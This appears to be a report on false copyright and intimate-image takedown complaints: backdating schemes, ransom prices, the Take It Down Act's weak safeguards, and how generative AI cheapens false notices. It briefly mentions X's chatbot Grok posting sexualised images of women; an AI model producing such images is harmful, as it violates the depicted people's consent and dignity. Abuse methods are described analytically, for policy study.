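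Twitter suspended the account twice, for 12 days in all. Kigogo got it back after the digital rights group Access Now helped and a Tanzanian journalist, Maria Sarungi Tsehai, wrote an open letter to Twitter's chief executive. Access Now told the BBC that it had dealt with nine cases of copyright complaints against Tanzanian accounts.

In December 2021 Twitter announced that it had suspended a network of 268 accounts. *The New Copyright Trolls* (Grossman, Giles et al., 2021) describes how the network operated. Its members copied text and images from critics of Tanzania's ruling party to WordPress sites and backdated the copies so that they seemed to come first. Fake accounts posing as Tanzanians or South Africans then filed copyright complaints with Twitter. Many of these accounts had earlier posed as Russians, which suggests that the work was partly outsourced to a Russian-speaking country.

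Grossman and colleagues describe the accounts as pro-government, but this does not prove that the government ran them. The researchers count at least two suspensions, both later reversed. The BBC mentions six prominent accounts that Twitter suspended after copyright complaints, so other people may also have filed complaints.

Commercial operators use the same method. Tax Policy Associates (2024), a British think tank, reports in *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* that it published an article criticising a public relations firm. Two apparently nonexistent companies then told Google that the think tank had copied the article from them. One pointed to a copy whose web address contained a date 19 days before the original's. A counter-notice restored the article.

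The think tank then searched Lumen, a public archive of takedown requests, for an odd phrase from the notices. It found 180 notices with identical text, from senders using names that included "Media Corporation". Several of these senders claimed to own the same article, which should have made Google suspicious. Google replied that it uses software and human reviewers to detect abuse, and that it knows about backdating. Earlier investigations had found a Spanish firm, Eliminalia, selling removals by this method, but the think tank could not tell whether Eliminalia was involved in the notices it found.

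### Backdated posts in Meta's Rights Manager

Meta's Rights Manager lets copyright owners act on copies of their work without filing a separate notice for each one. The owner uploads a reference file, and software looks for matching videos on Facebook and Instagram. The owner can then block a match, claim its advertising income, monitor it or report it, according to Meta's *How we protect intellectual property (IP) rights*. Someone the tool wrongly accepts as the owner of a stolen video can therefore use these options against the real owner.

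In two suits at the Delhi High Court, creators in India allege that scammers edited old Facebook posts in 2026 to insert the creators' new videos. They say the posts kept their old dates, so the stolen copies seemed to come first, and the scammers used them to claim ownership in Meta's Rights Manager. Bar and Bench's *Facebook's edit function misused to backdate posts and claim copyright* reports that one plaintiff, the financial educator Pushkar Raj Thakur, says dozens of his videos were removed, disabled or restricted. Thakur also says that Meta refused him access to Rights Manager while the scammers kept using it. He wants 20 million rupees in damages.

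Meta is better placed to catch the false date than Google or Twitter was, because the date is on its own service and it presumably records when a post changes. The plaintiffs say that Meta's automated system did not properly examine the edit history. In July Meta promised the court that it would not remove Thakur's videos because of copyright strikes before the next hearing. In August a judge hearing a creator's petition compared Meta's access policy to "giving the key to the robber and not to the owner", according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi HC asks Meta to explain its access policy* (2026).

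A third creator, Nitin Joshi, has asked the same court for a special investigation into organised extortion. Srivastava's *Delhi High Court seeks response from Centre, Meta on PIL* reports that his petition describes strikes obtained using edited posts, followed by demands for hundreds of thousands of rupees. Malwarebytes' *Copyright scammers get Instagram accounts suspended and demand payment* (2026) reports that Meta has admitted in a separate case that 13 copyright strikes against one Instagram user were fraudulent. This confirms that false claims can lead to strikes, but not that scammers used backdated posts to obtain them.

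### What removals and ransoms cost

Some of the money comes from clients who want something removed, and some from victims who want it back.

| What the money is for | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One takedown request, from a freelancer on Fiverr | From €20 | Waugh |
| Closing a YouTube channel | $3,000 to $5,000 | OCCRP |
| Getting a bookseller banned from Facebook and Instagram | $1,000 (alleged) | Van der Sar |
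| Withdrawing a false claim against a YouTube video | $380 per video | OCCRP |
| Not filing a third strike on YouTube | $75 to $400 | MCV |
| Withdrawing false strikes on Instagram | From $50 | The News International |

The last figure comes from The News International's *Instagram creators hit by new fake copyright strike scam* (2026). Most of these are asking prices, which do not prove that many people pay them. The prices also cover different services. A freelancer who charges €20 promises to send a request, while the man in the Monitori case was selling the closure of a channel. The man who targeted The Dog Book was apparently paid only after the pages had been offline long enough to satisfy his client.

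Sellers can also take money from both sides. Someone who pays thousands of dollars to silence a newsroom may not know that the seller will undo the work if the newsroom pays a fraction of that fee. Victims who pay a ransom can be targeted again. Malwarebytes reports that the owner of a history account on Instagram paid $50 in cryptocurrency because he expected Meta to take weeks, and the scammers immediately targeted him again.

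### How many more cases there are

In all four cases, the platform acted on the claim before hearing from the target, though a fairly simple check would have cast doubt on it. The senders used aliases or invented names, and nobody has proved who ordered the removals. Most of the targets had unusual ways of getting help. Press Gazette could ask Google for comment as a news outlet, Monitori belongs to an international network of journalists, and a well-known journalist wrote to Twitter's chief executive about Kigogo.

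Reporters are much more likely to hear about people like these than about a small shop whose page drops out of Google's results, especially if the owner never learns why. False notices that a platform rejects also rarely make the news. Published cases therefore cannot show how many false notices people send or what share succeed.

The available figures do not reliably show how common false copyright claims are. Waugh quotes research suggesting that a third of journalists who work in the global south or in exile have been targets of bogus copyright requests, but does not say how many journalists the researchers asked or how they chose them. Search industry practitioners say that the problem is growing, and a Search Engine Roundtable writer sees complaints about it daily, but people whose job is to repair search rankings will naturally see many such complaints.

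Google says that the vast majority of its copyright removals come from senders with a record of valid requests. This is plausible, but there could still be a lot of abuse. Waugh cites research that Google handles more than a million copyright requests a day and has 100 reviewers. If they reviewed every request, they would have less than three seconds for each one in an eight-hour day, so software must decide most of them. If, for illustration, only 1% of the requests came from senders without a good record, that would still be more than 10,000 a day.

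Lumen holds tens of millions of notices, but as Search Engine Journal explains, a notice in the archive may be false, and the platform may not have acted on it. Researchers can look for false notices by searching for repeated wording, as Tax Policy Associates did, but this catches only senders who reuse their text. They cannot do this for Facebook and Instagram because Meta, unlike Google, does not publish the requests it receives.

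## False claims to be the victim of intimate-image abuse

Intimate-image abuse is the sharing of sexual images of a person, real or AI-made, without that person's consent. For years, no US federal law required platforms to remove such images at a victim's request. Copyright law gave platforms a strong reason to remove infringing photographs, so a woman who had taken the picture herself could report her abuser for copyright infringement. Since May 2026, American victims have had a faster channel of their own. The sender has to supply very little information, which helps victims but would also help someone pretending to be one.

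### Why victims needed their own channel

Copyright complaints were always a poor way for victims to get intimate images removed. The copyright usually belongs to whoever took the photograph, so it doesn't help a woman whom somebody else filmed. X, formerly Twitter, also passes the complainant's name and street address to the person who posted the picture, who may be a violent former partner. Victims could instead use a platform's own reporting form. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (2025), a study based on interviews with 13 victims, describes these reporting processes as hostile, opaque and ineffective. People with bad experiences may be more willing to give such interviews, but an experiment on X points to a similar conclusion.

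Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, tested whether X treats a copyright complaint differently from a complaint about intimate images. They used AI to make nude pictures of five women who do not exist, and checked with face-recognition and image-search tools that the faces did not match any real person. They posted each picture ten times, from ten new accounts. Posing as the women, they reported 25 of the 50 posts through X's copyright form and 25 through its form for non-consensual nudity. Both messages asked X to remove the picture, but the first began with a claim to own the copyright and the second with "This is a photo of me".

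X removed all 25 pictures that the researchers had reported under copyright law, after about 20 hours on average, and temporarily suspended the five accounts that posted them. It removed none of the other 25 in three weeks and took no action against the accounts that had posted them.

The sample is smaller than it looks, because there were only five faces and X handled all the copyright reports about one face within minutes of each other. The nudity form, unlike the copyright form, required an official identity document. An invented woman cannot have one, so a missing or doubtful document may partly explain why those reports failed. But X never responded to them, whereas it did ask for more detail when the researchers tested a copyright notice that was too short. The pictures drew about eight views each and carried pornographic hashtags, so a moderator would have seen little to distinguish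 them from the consensual adult content that X allows.

The copyright half of the experiment is also a small test of false complaints, although Li and colleagues were studying how X treats victims. All 25 notices came from fictitious people at randomly generated addresses, and all 25 worked, which suggests that X was not checking who its copyright complainants were.

In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026), lead author Qiwei Li concludes that "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." Li also warns that a law requiring fast removals could cause other material to be removed.

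### What the Take It Down Act requires

Li and colleagues cite research by the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (CCRI), an American group that campaigns against intimate-image abuse, which found that one in eight American adults had suffered such abuse or been threatened with it. AI has since made anyone with a public photograph a possible victim. *Take It Down or Take It Too Far?* (Greeno, 2025) describes a case in Aledo, Texas, where a student used AI to turn innocent social media pictures of nine fellow students, all girls, into nudes. The New York Times estimated that X's chatbot, Grok, posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days around the start of 2026.

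The Aledo case helped persuade Congress to pass the Take It Down Act. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the bill, and Melania Trump later supported it, according to *Trump signs bipartisan Take It Down Act to fight ‘revenge porn’* (Ortutay, 2025). The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, TIME reported.

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. The Act's removal rules took effect on 19 May 2026. They cover websites and apps that are open to the public and mainly host material from users, as well as sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent. Email and broadband providers are exempt.

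A removal request under the Act must be in writing and contain four things:

1. the signature, physical or electronic, of the person in the image or of someone authorised to act for that person;
2. enough information for the platform to find the image;
3. a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information that would help the platform determine this;
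4. contact details.

Once a platform receives a valid request, it has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove any known identical copies. The duty to remove copies can spare victims from reporting each one. When Li and colleagues reported one copy of a picture to X, the other copies stayed up, even on the same account. But the duty also means that a single false request can remove every copy the platform finds.

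The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces these rules. In its guidance for businesses, the FTC lists a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. It also tells platforms to accept requests from people without an account, give each request a tracking number, and tell the sender whether they removed the image "or if not, why". The guidance doesn't cover checking who the sender is, dealing with false requests or hearing appeals.

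The removal part resembles the American copyright procedure, but most of the copyright procedure's protections for uploaders are missing.

| | Copyright notice (DMCA) | Removal request (Take It Down Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for the platform | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours |
| What the sender states | Good-faith belief; under penalty of perjury, authority to act for the owner | Good-faith belief |
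| If the sender lies | Damages, if the victim sues and proves the sender knew | No penalty in the Act |
| Telling the uploader | Needed to keep full protection for hosted material | No duty |
| Uploader's way back | Counter-notice | None in the Act |
| If the platform wrongly refuses | The copyright owner can sue for damages | The FTC can seek a penalty |

The removal part also lacks the exceptions that limit the criminal part. Publishing an image of an adult is a crime only if, among other things, the image is not a matter of public concern and the person did not voluntarily expose what it shows in a public or commercial setting. Neither condition applies to removal requests. Suppose a newspaper's social media account posts a photograph of a topless protest. A protester who never agreed to its publication could truthfully request its removal, even though the newspaper committed no offence.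 The Act therefore lets some honest complainants remove lawful reporting, and a false complainant can do the same by posing as one of them.

However, the Act covers only images that show nudity or sexual conduct. A reviewer can quickly reject a request against a product page or an ordinary news article, unless software removes the item without human review. False claims under the Act therefore have far fewer possible targets than false copyright claims, which can be made against almost anything. The people most at risk are those who publish nudity lawfully, such as adult performers, artists and sex educators, and the outlets that report on them.

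### What makes a request valid

The Act does not define a "valid" request, and ZwillGen's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, finds two reasonable interpretations. A request could be valid as soon as it contains the four required items, whether or not its claims are true. Or it could be valid only if the image is an intimate image that someone published without consent, in which case the platform has to judge whether the claims are true before it removes anything.

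The text gives some support to the more demanding interpretation. The third item includes information to help the platform "determine" that the person did not consent, which would be pointless if platforms had nothing to determine. The Act also requires platforms to remove images on a valid request from the person depicted or an authorised representative. An impostor is neither, so a platform breaks no rule by refusing a request if it is right that the requester is an impostor.

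A platform takes a greater legal risk by wrongly refusing a removal request than by wrongly granting one. Under the Act, a platform that removes an image in good faith is not liable, even if the image turns out to be lawful, as long as it acted on facts that made the unlawful publication apparent. ZwillGen notes that this protection is most certain in easy cases and least certain when the facts are disputed. Even without it, an uploader rarely has good grounds to sue over a removal, since American law gives platforms wide freedom over what they host. The Act does not give equal protection to a platform that refuses a request in good faith.

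Suppose a platform is 95% sure that a request is false, and the FTC would penalise one in ten wrongful refusals at the maximum rate of $53,088. Both probabilities are invented, but they give refusing an expected cost of about $265 (5% × 10% × $53,088), which is more than most single posts are worth to the company that hosts them. The real figure could be much lower, because the FTC can penalise only a failure to "reasonably comply", and one careful mistake may not count. Until the FTC or a court explains what "reasonably" means, a cautious lawyer will probably advise removal in most doubtful cases.

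Platforms already interpret their duties differently. In *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, Playboy asks for the four items and promises to act on a valid request. The web host Pressable warns that it may need more context to decide whether an image falls under the law, and suggests contacting the site's owner first if possible, which for some victims would mean writing to their abuser. VRChat, a virtual-reality social platform, warns on its help page *TAKE IT DOWN Act* that false or abusive reports may lead to action against the sender's account. That might deter existing users, but not people without accounts.

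### One request, 48 hours

Suppose Dana sells her own nude photographs through an account on a large social network. At six on a Friday evening, the network receives a request to remove 40 of them. The sender signs as her authorised representative, lists the posts, states that she believes in good faith that they were published without her consent, and gives a working email address. He is a former manager who wants to destroy her income. The network has until six on Sunday evening to act.

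Within minutes, a reviewer can confirm that the request includes all four required items, the links work, the pictures show nudity, and the same woman appears in each. The reviewer can also see that the account is three years old and has posted regularly. If the network pays Dana, it may hold her bank details and a copy of her identity document. The network can also check whether the same sender has made requests about other women. A long list of unrelated names would be suspicious, although a lawyer or a victims' charity would have such a list too.

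The reviewer cannot verify whether the man acts for Dana. The Act does not require him to prove his authority, which helps a parent or friend who writes for someone too distressed to do it. The reviewer can email him to ask for proof, but the Act does not pause the deadline while the network waits for an answer.

Asking the account holder doesn't settle whether the request is false. Dana replies within the hour that the pictures are hers and that she agreed to everything. But suppose the account belongs to a former boyfriend who has been posting real pictures of Dana under her name, and the request comes from her sister. He would send the same reply. He has plenty of photographs of Dana to support it, and the network's question would have warned him that she had found the account. The reviewer sees almost the same evidence in both cases, but should leave the pictures up in the first and remove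 them in the second.

The payment records are the best available evidence because the network collected them before the dispute began. If the identity document matches the face in the pictures, the reviewer has a good reason to refuse the complaint. Most accounts are not paid and have no such records. The reviewer has even less evidence if the picture shows no face. Under the Act, a birthmark or another recognisable feature can be enough to identify someone, so a false claimant could still pose as the person in the picture.

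If the network removes the 40 pictures, it does not have to tell Dana why or let her appeal, although its own rules may provide for this. In the EU, its duties under the DSA would apply. The FTC encourages platforms to share hashes, the digital fingerprints of removed images, with services that help other companies block copies. If the network shares hashes of Dana's pictures without further checks, other sites may block the pictures too.

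### Evidence of abuse since May 2026

No false request under the Act seems to have been publicly documented between 19 May and early December 2026. This is weak evidence that there have been none, because those involved have little reason to publicise one. Platforms do not have to tell uploaders about requests, so a performer whose picture is removed may assume it broke the network's ordinary nudity rules. The Act also does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, refuse or later find to be false.

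The government collects information about platforms' failures to remove images, but not about wrongful removals. When enforcement began, the FTC (2026) opened TakeItDown.ftc.gov for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or have no removal process. The site has no category for people whose lawful images were removed because of a false request. The FTC's September reminder, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), was also for people whose requests had failed.

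The enforcement reported so far has been aimed at platforms and websites. The FTC wrote to 15 companies before the deadline, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of their duties. It also sent warning letters to platforms that its staff believed had not complied. NCOSE's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), from an anti-pornography group that lobbied for the law, celebrates the first seizures of web domains. According to ZwillGen, the seizures came from a criminal case against sites accused of publishing AI-made images, not from the removal rules.

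Better evidence would not be hard to produce. Platforms could publish counts of requests, refusals and restored images, along with the share of requests from people who claim to represent someone else. A high restoration rate would suggest a problem, although some of the requests behind it would be honest mistakes. Platforms could also send redacted requests to Lumen so researchers could search them for repeated wording, as they do with copyright notices. The requests would need careful redaction, because even a name and a web address could expose a victim. The FTC could add a category for complaints from uploaders.

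Researchers could also repeat the Michigan experiment under the new law, again with AI-generated people. Some requests would claim to come from the person pictured, and others from a representative who gives no proof of authority. Li and colleagues considered such deception justified for a study of 50 posts with almost no audience, but a larger study would take up reviewers' time while real victims are waiting.

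### The argument over the Act

Supporters of the Act argue that the harm happens quickly. Cruz told TIME that quick removal would spare victims "repeated trauma". Li and colleagues cite research that attention to online content peaks within about 30 hours, so a careful week-long review would come too late for most victims. A platform can restore an image it removed by mistake, but it can't make viewers forget one that stayed up for a week. Meta and Snap supported the bill. Large companies like these already had reporting forms and matching software, so the new duties probably cost them less than they cost a small forum.

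The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, agrees that intimate-image abuse is a serious problem but argues that the Act lets powerful people force platforms to remove lawful speech they dislike. It adds that 48 states already had laws against such abuse. Those laws mostly punish the person who shared the image, however, and Li and colleagues note that they do little to get it taken down. Miers (2025) also accepts that the harm is serious but calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship" in the legal critique *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*. Critics often quote Donald Trump, who told Congress in 2025, "I'm going to use that bill for myself".

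The removal rules cover only intimate images, so they do not let a president erase ordinary criticism. But a politician can demand the removal of a realistic AI-made nude of themselves, even if it is satire, and the platform has no public-interest exception to rely on. Greeno criticises the Act for its ambiguous wording and few exceptions, and a narrowly worded exception would address part of this criticism.

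CCRI's objection is harder to dismiss, because the group had campaigned for years to make intimate-image abuse a federal crime. It welcomed the criminal provisions but opposed the removal provisions as too open to misuse. CCRI warned that false requests could bury genuine ones and that platforms on good terms with the government might ignore victims without fear of FTC enforcement. If that is right, false complaints harm victims as well as uploaders, and a law without safeguards could fail to protect them.

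How much these warnings matter depends largely on the share of requests that are false. Suppose an extra check stops 80% of false requests but also turns away 5% of genuine victims, because they have no suitable document or give up. With 1,000 genuine requests and 20 false ones, the check stops 16 false requests and turns away 50 victims. With 200 false requests, it stops 160 and still turns away 50 victims. These figures are invented, and nobody has published the real ones. If false requests are as rare as in the first case, Congress was probably right to require so little of the sender, particularly as most people would consider leaving a real victim's image online worse than wrongly removing a legitimate one.

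This does not explain why the uploader has no remedy afterwards, since an appeal after removal would not delay it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) suggests that platforms consider their own restoration procedures, which the Act does not prohibit. Congress could not simply copy the counter-notice from copyright law, because an abuser could then get a victim's picture put back online with one false statement unless she went to court. Someone at the platform would have to examine the evidence and decide whether to restore the picture.

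### Comparable duties in other countries

Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, sharing intimate images without consent is a priority offence for platforms. A platform that learns of such an image must remove it swiftly, and Ofcom, the regulator, can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. The platform must judge whether it has reasonable grounds to infer that the content is illegal, and it must let an uploader complain about a removal. The American Act leaves both points open. In February 2026 the British government said it would also set a 48-hour limit for removing intimate images, which would put British reviewers under the same time pressure as American ones.

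The EU's Digital Services Act sets no fixed number of hours for removal. It requires the illegality to be plain, which is hard to establish when legality depends on consent, because the picture itself seldom shows whether the person agreed to its publication. Both false claimants and genuine victims with no evidence beyond their word are therefore less likely to succeed than under the American rule.

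Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, a victim can complain to the eSafety Commissioner, an independent regulator that can order a platform to remove an intimate image within 24 hours. The regulator examines the complaint before issuing an order, so a false claimant has to deceive an investigator who can ask questions, rather than a platform reviewer working against a deadline. However, the 24 hours begin only when the platform receives the order, so a victim may wait much longer if the regulator has too few investigators.

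## What generative AI changes in the cost of a false complaint

A removal request under the Take It Down Act takes minutes to write because the Act requires little of the sender, but most legal notices take longer. The sender may have to find a plausible original for a copyright claim, explain which law a post breaks, or tell a believable story about the harm it has done. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound on request, can do much of this work for a few cents. Whether false complaints increase depends on how much the work of writing them was deterring people.

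### When a false complaint pays

For a sender who cares only about money, a false complaint pays when

p × V > c + s × F

Here p is the chance that the platform removes the content, V is the value of the removal to the sender, c is the cost of filing, s is the chance of punishment and F is the cost of that punishment. V might be a client's fee, a rival's lost sales or a ransom. According to OCCRP, one claimant wanted $380 per video from Monitori to withdraw his complaints.

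Suppose V is $3,000 and there is no punishment. If it costs $20 for a person to research and write the notice, the complaint is profitable when p is above 0.67%, or one success in 150 attempts. If AI cuts the cost to ten cents, it is profitable when p is above 0.003%, or one success in 30,000. Both costs are illustrative, though $20 is close to what a freelancer on Fiverr charges for a takedown request.

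Copyright notices sent to Google give a rough measurement of p. Research by the takedown archive Lumen, cited by a law blog at York University in Canada, identified 33,988 deliberately fraudulent notices sent between June 2019 and January 2022. About 300 of them worked, so p was a little under 1%. A sender would have needed more than 100 notices for each success, which would have cost over $2,000 by hand or about $11 with AI. The true p may be higher, because a notice good enough to fool Google could also have fooled the researchers.

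A lower filing cost makes little difference where false complaints already usually succeed. When Li and colleagues sent 25 copyright notices to X under made-up identities, X removed all 25 pictures. At that success rate, a $20 filing cost is no obstacle. AI matters more on platforms that reject most false notices, and for removals that are worth little to the filer. Someone who would gain only $50 from getting a bad review removed needs a 40% chance of success to break even if filing costs $20, but only 0.2% if it costs ten cents. Small shops and hobby bloggers, who were hardly worth attacking before, could therefore become targets.

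As filing gets cheaper, punishment matters more. In 2004 the voting-machine company Diebold had to pay $125,000 to students who had published its leaked emails, according to Plagiarism Today's *What Happens When AI Files Bad DMCA Takedowns*. If one false notice in 10,000 led to a penalty of that size, the expected cost of each false notice would rise by $12.50.

| Filing cost | Expected punishment | p needed if V = $3,000 | p needed if V = $50 |
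|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | None | 0.67% | 40% |
| $0.10 | None | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| $20 | $12.50 | 1.08% | 65% |
| $0.10 | $12.50 | 0.42% | 25% |

Even this small risk of punishment would restore more than half of the barrier that AI removes by making complaints cheaper to write. In practice the risk is probably even smaller, because an American victim has to prove that the sender knowingly misrepresented something. Plagiarism Today, whose author sells takedown services, argues that AI gives senders some deniability, because they can say they set up the system as well as they could and never meant to file a false notice.

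A federal court in Massachusetts has since made such a defence easier. *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (Gedlu, 2026) reports that the court accepted a copyright owner's subjective belief in infringement as enough, even if the belief is unreasonable and self-serving. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represents the journalists and published the article, will appeal. If other courts follow this ruling, a sender who sincerely trusts a careless AI tool will face little risk of liability. Someone who knows that a claim is false would still be liable, if the victim can find them.

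### Which complaints AI makes cheaper

AI makes flagging almost no easier, because a flag takes only a few clicks and ordinary scripts can already file flags in bulk. A mass reporter mainly needs accounts that the platform has not yet blocked, and better prose does not help obtain them.

Generative AI makes it easier to write a false notice that includes a free-text explanation. Someone with no legal training can now ask a chatbot to argue fluently, in the reviewer's language, that a post is illegal, cite the article of the law it supposedly breaks, and reword the argument for each target. Until recently, this took a lawyer or at least some time.

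AI also makes it easy to produce supporting material for a claim, including forged identity documents. In 2024 Ernie Smith, who publishes the website Tedium, received a copyright notice about an image from a law firm called Commonwealth Legal. The lawyers did not exist, according to 404 Media's *A ‘Law Firm’ of AI Generated Lawyers Is Sending Fake Threats*. AI Incident Database's *Fake AI-Generated Law Firms Sent Fake DMCA Notices to Increase SEO* records that their portraits came from an image generator and their biographies were fictitious. The senders wanted website owners to add links to a client's site to raise its position in search results. They wrote to the owners directly, so no platform had to judge the claim, but a reviewer who looked up the firm would have found a website with a full staff page.

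### Automattic's rejected notices

If generative AI had already transformed false complaints by making them easier to write, the change should appear in the records of a company that reads complaints closely. Automattic, which runs the blogging services WordPress.com and Tumblr, has people review every copyright notice and has published the results for over a decade. In the second half of 2025, it processed 2,431 notices about WordPress.com and rejected 86% of them.

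Automattic blames AI for part of this. Its *Transparency Report Update* (2026) reports that a removal service called Enforcity sent the company large volumes of AI-generated notices about content that did not exist, and that staff had to process 838 unusable ones. Enforcity presented the notices as protecting creators on OnlyFans, a subscription site used mostly for adult content. The links led to empty pages or to searches on WordPress sites that returned no results. If each notice took five minutes to review, all 838 would take one reviewer about 70 hours.

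Enforcity replied that it was refining its software's checks and looking into whether someone had sent notices in its name without permission. It also said that Google removes 95.6% of the links Enforcity reports. Automattic contacted Enforcity repeatedly from September 2025, and the notices stopped in early 2026.

The overall rejection rate was high long before this. The 2017 and 2020 figures come from TorrentFreak's *WordPress Reports Surge in ‘Piracy’ Takedown Notices, Rejects 78%* and *WordPress Rejected 83% of all DMCA Takedown Notices Last Year*, and the later ones from Automattic.

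| Period | Notices | Share that led to any removal |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2017 | 9,273 | 22% |
| All of 2020 | 18,594 | 17% |
| January–June 2023 | 2,412 | 14% |
| July–December 2023 | 2,984 | 14% |
| July–December 2024 | 2,016 | 16% |
| July–December 2025 | 2,431 | 14% |
| July–December 2025, without Enforcity | 1,593 | About 21% |

The last row assumes that all 838 Enforcity notices are among the 2,431. Some of them concerned WordPress VIP, a separate service for large customers, so the true share without Enforcity is between 14% and 21%. If the assumption is right, notices from all other senders fell by about a fifth from a year earlier, and Enforcity, which uses AI, accounts for the whole increase in the total.

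Enforcity therefore made the figures worse, but only to about the level of 2023, when paid removal companies were making the same kind of mistake. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2023) says that most of the incomplete notices in early 2023 seemed to come from automated services, and that many concerned pages Automattic did not host. The steepest rise in bad notices came between early 2016 and early 2017, when the number of notices more than doubled, the number that led to a removal fell slightly, and the rejection rate rose from 42% to 78%.

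Most rejected notices are not clear lies either, since Automattic rejects the majority as incomplete, a category that includes duplicates. Its separate "abusive" category covers notices that target fair use, claim material that nobody can copyright, or misrepresent who owns it. This category is closer to the false complaints in the earlier cases, and its share has hardly changed, from 7% in early 2017 to 8% in both late 2023 and late 2024. A fake that fooled the reviewers would count as a successful notice, so these figures can't show whether AI has made the best fakes better.

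The model needs a small change to explain a sender like Enforcity. Automattic suspects that such companies earn money for sending notices whether or not the notices are legitimate. If so, p barely matters to them. At an invented fee of 50 cents per notice, a company would lose money if each notice cost $20 to write but profit if each cost ten cents, even if platforms rejected every notice. Its customers, who think they are buying removals, would bear much of the loss, and reviewers would bear the rest.

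Some other services reject a much smaller share. In 2020 Reddit rejected 27% of takedown requests, Google roughly 10% and Microsoft's search engine Bing less than 0.5%, according to TorrentFreak. In the first half of 2026 Microsoft accepted 99.71% of the 254.7 million links that people asked it to remove from Bing. That is about 16 links a second, so people can have checked only a few of them. Microsoft's figures are not exactly comparable with Automattic's, because Microsoft counts links and leaves out requests that do not meet the legal requirements, while Automattic counts whole notices. Most of the links probably did lead to pirated material, but a false notice that includes everything required is far more likely to succeed at a service that accepts nearly all requests than at one where someone opens the link.

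### Why a flood of reports may be genuine

Copyright reports about files stored by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, rose from 11,508 in the second half of 2024 to 124,872 in the first half of 2025. Cloudflare's *Transparency Report* for that period shows that the share of reports leading to action also rose, from 12% to 44%, so the increase doesn't appear to be simply a flood of false complaints written with AI.

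Cloudflare explains that it had worked with copyright owners on a better process for reporting illegal sports streams. Of the 54,357 reports that led to action, software resolved 52,704, typically in less than an hour. The other 1,653 are close to the previous half-year's total of 1,394, so nearly all of the growth came through the new process. The number of reports that led to no action also grew, from about 10,000 to about 70,000. Cloudflare lists incomplete or invalid reports and content it had already dealt with as common reasons. When many people report the same football match, some reports will inevitably be duplicates.

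The higher success rate does not prove that the reports were accurate, because software made most of the decisions and could have accepted a wrong report as quickly as a right one. Uploaders filed only four counter-notices or appeals in the half-year, which suggests few mistakes, but pirates seldom appeal and some innocent customers may not have known how.

A flood of reports can also cause trouble when the abuse is real. According to Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* for late 2024, the company received 13,554 trademark notices about gambling spam and 129 about everything else. Many were duplicates, and the company could not act on 7,426 of all the trademark notices. Automattic does not mention AI in connection with them. The other 129 notices had to wait in the same queue, and some were presumably urgent.

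### A musician against an AI content company

AI may affect copyright claims most through the works that people claim to own. YouTube lets some rights holders register recordings with Content ID, which compares new uploads with a library of reference files and makes claims automatically. Someone who registers thousands of cheap AI-assisted tracks has thousands of chances to match other people's music.

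During the pandemic, the writer and musician Samantha Shokin recorded a 50-second version of the traditional Bulgarian song "Bre Petrunko". She put it on YouTube two years later, and it drew about 125,000 views. In October 2026 the video disappeared because a company called Media Nov Records had claimed the copyright. *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (Gault, 2026) describes her attempts to get it back.

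YouTube refused both of Shokin's counter-notices, saying it was "unclear to us" whether she had a valid reason, and told her to contact the copyright holder. Media Nov did not answer her emails, and its telephone number did not seem to work. She told Gault that she could not get in touch with a human being.

Media Nov said it operated 500 channels. Gault's outlet, 404 Media, found AI images and repetitive electronic music on those it examined. The company claimed on its website that it had existed since 1996, but corporate records date it to 2025, years after Shokin made the recording. The company also advertised automated takedowns and AI that recognises its clients' music.

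After 404 Media contacted Media Nov, the company asked Shokin for her original audio files and other proof of ownership. Minutes later it withdrew the claim, saying the video had "not generated revenue or received views". It blamed its earlier silence on its spam folder, insisted it was not giving up any rights, and threatened legal action. YouTube restored the video about a day later, according to TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026).

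Media Nov never identified the track in its catalogue that triggered the claim. One possible explanation involves Loopmasters, a company that sold Shokin's voice in a sample pack without knowing it was hers, and later paid her royalties. DJs used the sample in dozens of songs. If one of those songs, or something made from it, ended up in Media Nov's catalogue, matching software could have mistaken her original for the copy. In that case Media Nov may not have lied. But it claimed a recording older than the company without checking, and then ignored Shokin, who made it, which is careless enough to count as a false complaint.

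Techdirt's *YouTuber Copyright Struck After Others Layer AI Voiceovers On Video Game Music* describes how several people added AI voices to music from the game *Silent Hill 2* and set up automatic enforcement for the results, which led to two claims against a man who had posted a video of himself playing the game. The folk singer Murphy Campbell found AI covers of her songs on her own Spotify profile in January 2026. In a separate incident, someone used a music distributor's access to Content ID to claim her YouTube videos, according to Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026), although the songs had been in the public domain for over a century.

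Matching software made bad claims long before generative AI existed, and YouTube's own refusals kept Shokin's video offline. But AI makes it cheap to build a large catalogue, and every track in it can generate claims without anyone deciding to file one. In the model, c is then close to zero for each claim, and the catalogue's owner may not know who the claims are against.

### What happened to curl's security reports

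Software projects, like platforms, take reports from strangers. The volunteers and staff behind curl, a free program that moves data between computers and runs on billions of devices, ask outsiders to report security flaws, and from 2019 they paid for real ones through a "bug bounty". The project's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has publicly described how the reports changed as AI spread.

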